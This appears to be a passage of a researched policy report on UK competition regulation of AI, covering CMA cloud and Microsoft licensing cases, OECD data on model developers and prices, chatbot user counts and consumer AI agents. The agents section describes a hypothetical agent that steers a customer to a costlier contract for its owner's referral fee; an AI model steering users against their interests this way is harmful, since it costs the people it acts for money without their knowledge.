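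The timing makes Foxglove's charge somewhat plausible, since the CMA announced the OpenAI decision only six weeks after Bokkerink's removal. However, the CMA had already found in 2024, when he was still chair, that the Mistral deal and both Anthropic partnerships fell outside the merger rules. Political pressure may have affected how hard the CMA looked for a way to continue the OpenAI case, but the result can be explained without it.

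Coscelli discussed the new policy on 22 April 2025 in *The CMA Adopts a Growth Agenda*, an episode of the podcast Rethinking Antitrust about what the policy meant for enforcement and whether the CMA had always supported growth. Eben and Reader cite several of his remarks, none of which concerns AI. He recalled that early in his tenure senior Conservative ministers had told him to be "more interventionist" and help the average consumer, which he attributed to how they interpreted the Brexit vote. He also said that large investors had complained that the threat of CMA enforcement was a reason not to invest in the UK. He thought that removing a chair who came from business and understood growth did not look clever "from a PR point of view", but that ministers meant the choice of a former Amazon executive to show they were serious about growth.

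Coscelli's account of the ministers' message makes the CMA's tougher years look partly like a response to an earlier government, and not just the agency's own ambition. It is also convenient for him, since he led the CMA in those years. The investors' complaints need similar caution because, as Eben and Reader note, companies that want their mergers cleared have a motive to exaggerate.

### Cloud and the new powers

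While ministers were urging restraint, the CMA gained the powers that Coscelli had wanted before he left. The digital markets provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act came into force in January 2025. They let the CMA investigate a firm, designate it as having strategic market status in a particular activity, and then impose conduct rules or other measures to open up the market. The first designations came in October 2025 and covered Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*. None of them treats the supply of foundation models as a separate activity. The CMA can reach AI through the markets where companies sell it or rent the compute to run it, but whether it does depends on which cases it chooses.

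The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* began in October 2023 and ended on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, each receiving up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services. Google was third, with a much smaller share. Customers found it expensive and technically difficult to change provider or use several at once. Part of the expense came from egress fees, which a provider charges a customer for moving data out of its cloud.

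Microsoft's software licences were a separate problem. The CMA found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its key business software than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company needs computing that costs £100 from any provider, and the software costs £20 on Azure but £50 on Amazon's cloud. Amazon would have to cut its computing price by £30 to match Azure's total price, even if its service were equally good. Microsoft could therefore weaken a rival without refusing to supply it.

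The connection with AI is less direct than Cardell's 2024 warnings might suggest. In provisional findings from January 2025, which it cites in its OpenAI decision, the CMA said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had strong positions in renting out the specialised chips that AI needs, but that access to foundation models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another. On that evidence, having an exclusive model did not yet tip the cloud market towards one provider, though control of chips could still affect who could build a model.

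The inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* notes, but it instead recommended that the CMA's board consider strategic market status for Amazon and Microsoft. On 25 March 2026 the board decided to put off any status investigation into cloud. The CMA published the board's plan six days later in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft promised to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, to lower them for customers who use several clouds, and to connect their data centres more directly to each other's and Google's. The CMA said it would review progress after six months. Gurr took no part in the board's decision.

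The board did decide to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on licensing. This case is closer to the second risk in the update paper. Microsoft is putting AI assistants into programs that most British businesses already use, and the CMA wants rival assistants to work with those programs too. The case also resembles Carugati's hypothetical in which Microsoft ties Office to GPT.

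On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, and it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). On the same day it said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to ease switching between clouds, and it kept a full investigation of the sector under review (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two technical obstacles: the systems that control who can log in, and Kubernetes, a common tool for running applications (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The EU may go further. Hale's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) reported on 4 December that both companies could become "gatekeepers", the firms that face the strictest duties under the EU's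 digital markets law.

### Whether a lighter touch makes sense

ICLE, the American think tank that had opposed early intervention on data, told the UK government that wrongful intervention usually does more damage than failing to stop real harm, especially in innovative markets. New competitors may correct a mistaken decision to leave a company alone, whereas a bad rule can last for years. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) describes the cloud market as "intensely competitive" and says that Google's cloud business grew faster than Amazon's or Microsoft's in late 2025. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, and Google's smaller business can more easily grow fast. But if Google keeps growing faster than its rivals, the market shares that the CMA relied on will become a worse guide to competition.

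ICLE's argument depends on markets correcting themselves, and Coscelli doubted that digital platform markets would. Once a market has tipped, the rival that might have corrected it may be gone. By 2024, new developers were steadily entering the foundation model market, which supported ICLE's argument, but the cloud findings supported Coscelli's view. This suggests that regulators should be more patient with new AI products than with control of the infrastructure those products run on.

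Supporters of lighter enforcement also expect it to attract investment. William Kovacic and John Vickers, who once led American and British competition authorities, replied that investment depends on taxes, planning, energy and employment policy, and that weaker enforcement "won't help". Bokkerink wanted competition policy to serve smaller innovators as well as incumbents that lobby to protect their position. When a start-up pays too much for compute, its investors are also harmed.

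Voluntary promises are faster than formal intervention. The CMA obtained changes to egress fees eight months after its cloud report, while a formal investigation alone would have taken about nine. But Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* stresses that the promises are non-binding, and by October 2026 the CMA itself thought them insufficient. Balanced Economy Project's *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* predicted in 2025 that meaningful intervention would take until about 2027. That now looks about right for Microsoft's licences, but the CMA has not opened a strategic market status investigation into Amazon.

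## Late 2025 and 2026: has the market tipped?

On 29 September 2025 Keystone held an event in London on AI and competition policy. Susan Athey, the firm's chief scientific officer and a former chief economist of both Microsoft and the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the keynote. Coscelli then joined a panel with Jonathan Kanter and Doha Mekki, who had each led the antitrust division. Keystone's write-up, *Live from London*, omits the year, but the event must have been in 2025 because Kanter and Mekki were still in government in September 2024 and the page was online by May 2026.

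According to the write-up, the speakers expected some of today's large technology companies to remain powerful, but thought that several global players, rather than one dominant one, would shape AI. They argued that customers' needs are too varied for one product to meet, and that rival governments will promote their own countries' systems. They also warned of monopolisation and wanted authorities to act in time to keep markets open. Keystone attributes these views to "our speakers" jointly, so they are not evidence of what Coscelli himself thinks.

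The prediction is weaker than it sounds, because a market with "multiple global players" could still have tipped towards a few firms. The argument about governments also includes rivals that some customers can't use. If America and China each have one leading supplier, a British hospital that rules out Chinese software on security grounds can use only the American one.

Coscelli's own statements from 2025 are about industrial policy. In *Industrial Policy and Competition Policy* (2025), slides for a Swedish Competition Authority conference in May, he listed lax competition enforcement among the tools that distort markets. He suggested that governments award subsidies for chip factories through an open contest, so that the money does not entrench one company. The slides do not discuss AI models. In March 2026 he spoke at a London conference on technology, media and telecoms. The Global Competition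 Review programme lists him on the telecoms panel but on neither of the two AI panels, which included lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta. There is no public record of what he said there, or of any later remark by him on AI.

### Chips and cloud

Concentration is clearest at the start of the AI value chain, and much of it predates ChatGPT. The OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the cloud market. These figures are three years old, and Carugati's estimate of the cloud providers' share was lower even then.

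The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, an increase of 65%. Not all of this spending is for AI, and a start-up can rent computing power instead of matching it, though renting carries the risks that the CMA described in 2024. The OECD expects energy shocks and supply disruptions to favour large companies that own their infrastructure.

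Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), an article on the economics consultancy's website, takes a calmer view. It accepts that hardware supply is concentrated, but finds little evidence that existing competition law is inadequate and treats shortages as the main worry so far. The views are the authors' own, not those of the firm, which, like Keystone, has clients in this field.

### Frontier and open-weight models

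The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models in use rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers at what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and developers usually stayed there for only a few months.

A model is on this frontier if no other model offers the same quality or better for less money. Suppose one model scores 90 on a set of tests and costs $10 for a given amount of text, a second scores 70 and costs $1, and a third scores 65 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not, because the second is better and cheaper. A developer can therefore reach the frontier with a cheap, mid-quality model, so the rise to eight does not mean that eight companies can build the best models. The strongest models on public sale in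 late 2026 come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The OECD itself calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers do not necessarily pay less in total, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) process far more text per job. If the price per word falls by 80% and a job takes ten times as many words, the job costs twice as much.

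Falling prices and frequent changes of leader cannot show whether the market will tip. Coscelli said in 2020 that firms may compete for a whole market, and he repeated the point in his 2025 slides. He was not discussing AI, but Compass Lexecon's authors apply much the same idea to it. They suggest that the $1 trillion of capital spending expected worldwide in 2026 may be a race driven by the hope of unusually high profits once the market has tipped. If they are right, customers are getting good prices now because the companies expect to raise them later. Better signs of tipping would be each leader staying ahead longer than the last, fewer developers at the frontier, or prices that stop falling while costs continue to fall.

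Self-improving AI, a new kind of feedback loop, might produce those signs. The OECD lists it among the features of the model market that could make a lead last. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If the best model also speeds up work on its successor, its owner can pull ahead without user data, and the remedy Keystone had in mind in 2023, making a leader share such data, would not prevent this. The owner might also keep its most capable model for itself or for chosen partners, which the OECD treats as a form of foreclosure. The OECD's data stop in April 2026, and until then the lead was still changing hands too often for this loop to have decided the contest.

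Open-weight models have survived, which the CMA thought uncertain in 2023. The best are now Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. That lag matters to a company that sells a coding agent and needs the strongest model available, but much less for routine work. The OECD says open models lower the cost of entry, put pressure on incumbents' prices and make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. It adds that a popular open standard can also draw developers into one company's products.

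This restraint on prices depends on companies choosing to release open models. Meta's models were the obvious base for cheap adaptation in 2023, and by 2026 Chinese developers' models had taken over that role. If those developers stopped releasing their best models openly, or Western governments restricted the use of those models, closed models would face weaker competition within a year or so, because an old open model loses value as newer models improve.

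### Chatbots and other applications

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. In October, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

OpenAI's figure is for weekly users and Gemini's is for monthly users. Gemini cannot have more users in a typical week than in a month, and it probably has fewer, because some people don't open it every week. OpenAI is therefore ahead, probably by more than the 200 million that separates the two figures.

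OpenAI does not seem to be pulling further away, however. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* reports OpenAI's figure for October 2025. That weekly figure was about 1.23 times Gemini's monthly one, and a year later the ratio was 1.2. The comparison is crude, since the newer OpenAI figure may cover more than ChatGPT, but a market tipping towards OpenAI alone should have raised the ratio. The market could still be tipping towards OpenAI and Google together, and the figures don't show how many people use both. If many do, Google can win a person's shopping questions while OpenAI keeps that person's work.

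*Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), an article from George Washington University's competition lab, argues that tipping, consumer lock-in and foreclosure are most likely in applications, although policymakers have paid more attention to chips, cloud and data. It says the danger is greatest on phones, where Apple and Google control the operating system and can build a model into it. The OECD also lists tipping as a risk in applications and names default settings, exclusive deals and bundling as causes.

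Economists at Compass Lexecon are less sure. They accept that the contest between chatbots "may well tip", but doubt that chatbots lock people in as operating systems and app stores did. A person can try another chatbot in a minute, whereas someone who leaves the iPhone has to replace the phone and many of the apps. They add that some markets tip for sound economic reasons, since one large network may serve people better than five small ones. They think an authority should worry instead about a market that tips to the wrong company because that company tied its AI to something else it owned.

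Their doubt about lock-in is convincing for the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered one question at a time, but less so for an assistant that remembers its user and has permission to spend money.

### AI agents and the default assistant

Someone searching for a broadband contract sees a list and can scroll past the advertisements, but if they ask an agent to arrange one, they may see only the result. The agent decides which suppliers to consider, picks one and pays.

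Suppose one contract costs £28 a month and an equivalent one costs £30, both for 18 months. The more expensive supplier pays £20 per new customer to the company that owns the AI agent. If the agent chooses that supplier, its owner gains £20 and the customer pays £36 more, probably without seeing the cheaper offer. The owner gains more power if most people keep the agent that came with their phone. Suppliers would then lose too many customers if the agent left them out, so its owner could charge them for access. This would be a two-sided market, with households on one side and shops, insurers and banks on the other.

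The CMA examined these risks in *Agentic AI and consumers*, published on 9 March 2026. It warned that agents might steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less well, and that personalisation could make the steering harder to notice. It also warned of lock-in. People would find it hard to leave an agent that has stored years of their preferences if a rival cannot read its memory, and such closed systems could entrench incumbents. The CMA wanted common technical standards and a way for people to move their data between agents, so that companies would innovate in services rather than fight for control of "the agent layer itself".

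The CMA did not propose new powers or rules for agents. Most businesses were still using them cautiously and for narrow tasks, and the CMA thought that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could stunt growth. In *AI and consumer markets*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns more bluntly than the CMA did that companies that control models, cloud services or operating systems might favour their own agents or shut out competitors' agents.

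Consumer agents reached Britain sooner than this caution might have suggested. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) expected similar products within months. The CMA had spent several weeks discussing the launch with Meta, which made its terms fairer to consumers as a result. The CMA's statement that day dealt with consumer law, under which people must be told clearly what the agent can do and must be able to control it. The statement did not address the separate question of whether an owner may favour its own services through an agent.

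The CMA has gone further on defaults, using its powers over Google's search business. On 23 September the CMA (2026) proposed requiring Google to ask people to choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, and every year after that. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could be among the options if they met technical and security conditions. Google contested the plan and OpenAI wanted wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The small search engine DuckDuckGo objected that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps.

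DuckDuckGo's objection is serious. A choice screen filled with the best-known names would weaken Google's hold on search but might also strengthen the leading chatbot. The proposal also covers only the choice of search service. A phone maker could still decide which assistant may read messages or make payments, and for an agent those permissions matter more than a place on a choice screen. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

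### Acting before a market tips

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, wants the CMA to move faster on cloud and to stop dominance from becoming entrenched in new AI markets. Its paper *Bottleneck Britain* argues that the digital markets law is sound but that senior politicians have failed to support its use. It asks ministers for a new strategic steer that prioritises lower barriers for challengers over investment by incumbents.

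The think tank also commissioned a poll of 417 businesses, reported in *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026). More than a third said that in the past two years they had decided not to offer a product because a major technology company dominated the market. About two thirds said that leaving their main technology provider would be costly, disruptive or impossible. The pollsters chose firms that rely heavily on large platforms, so the results do not describe British business as a whole. The published figures also do not separate AI from search, software and cloud. They are better evidence for speeding up the cloud work than for the claim that AI markets are about to tip.

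Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, responded in a speech at an event on the report. In *On track* (2026), he left ministers to address the government's steer and said that the CMA was following the timetable it had announced. It would intervene only where the benefits outweighed the costs. But he said that the CMA had accepted voluntary commitments early on because the problems were fairly well understood, and that people should not expect such commitments everywhere as the issues got harder. On AI, he wanted buyers of business software to be able to "mix and match" services from competing suppliers.

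Compass Lexecon makes the best argument for waiting. If a market tips, the most likely remedy is to make the winner's product work with its rivals' products, and an authority should still be able to order that afterwards. ICLE likewise opposes mechanically applying the rules written for big platforms to AI assistants and agents. *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, an academic article, takes the opposite position, that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it.

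The case for acting early on agents is stronger for some measures than for others. Developers can make an agent's memory portable fairly easily while few people have one, but this becomes much harder once hundreds of millions have built up years of records in incompatible formats. A portability rule also does little harm if the market turns out not to tip. The CMA already has some experience with such rules, having imposed a data portability requirement on Google's search business in June 2026. Rules on which companies may offer an agent, or what they may bundle with it, would be much riskier now, because nobody yet knows which combinations people will find useful.
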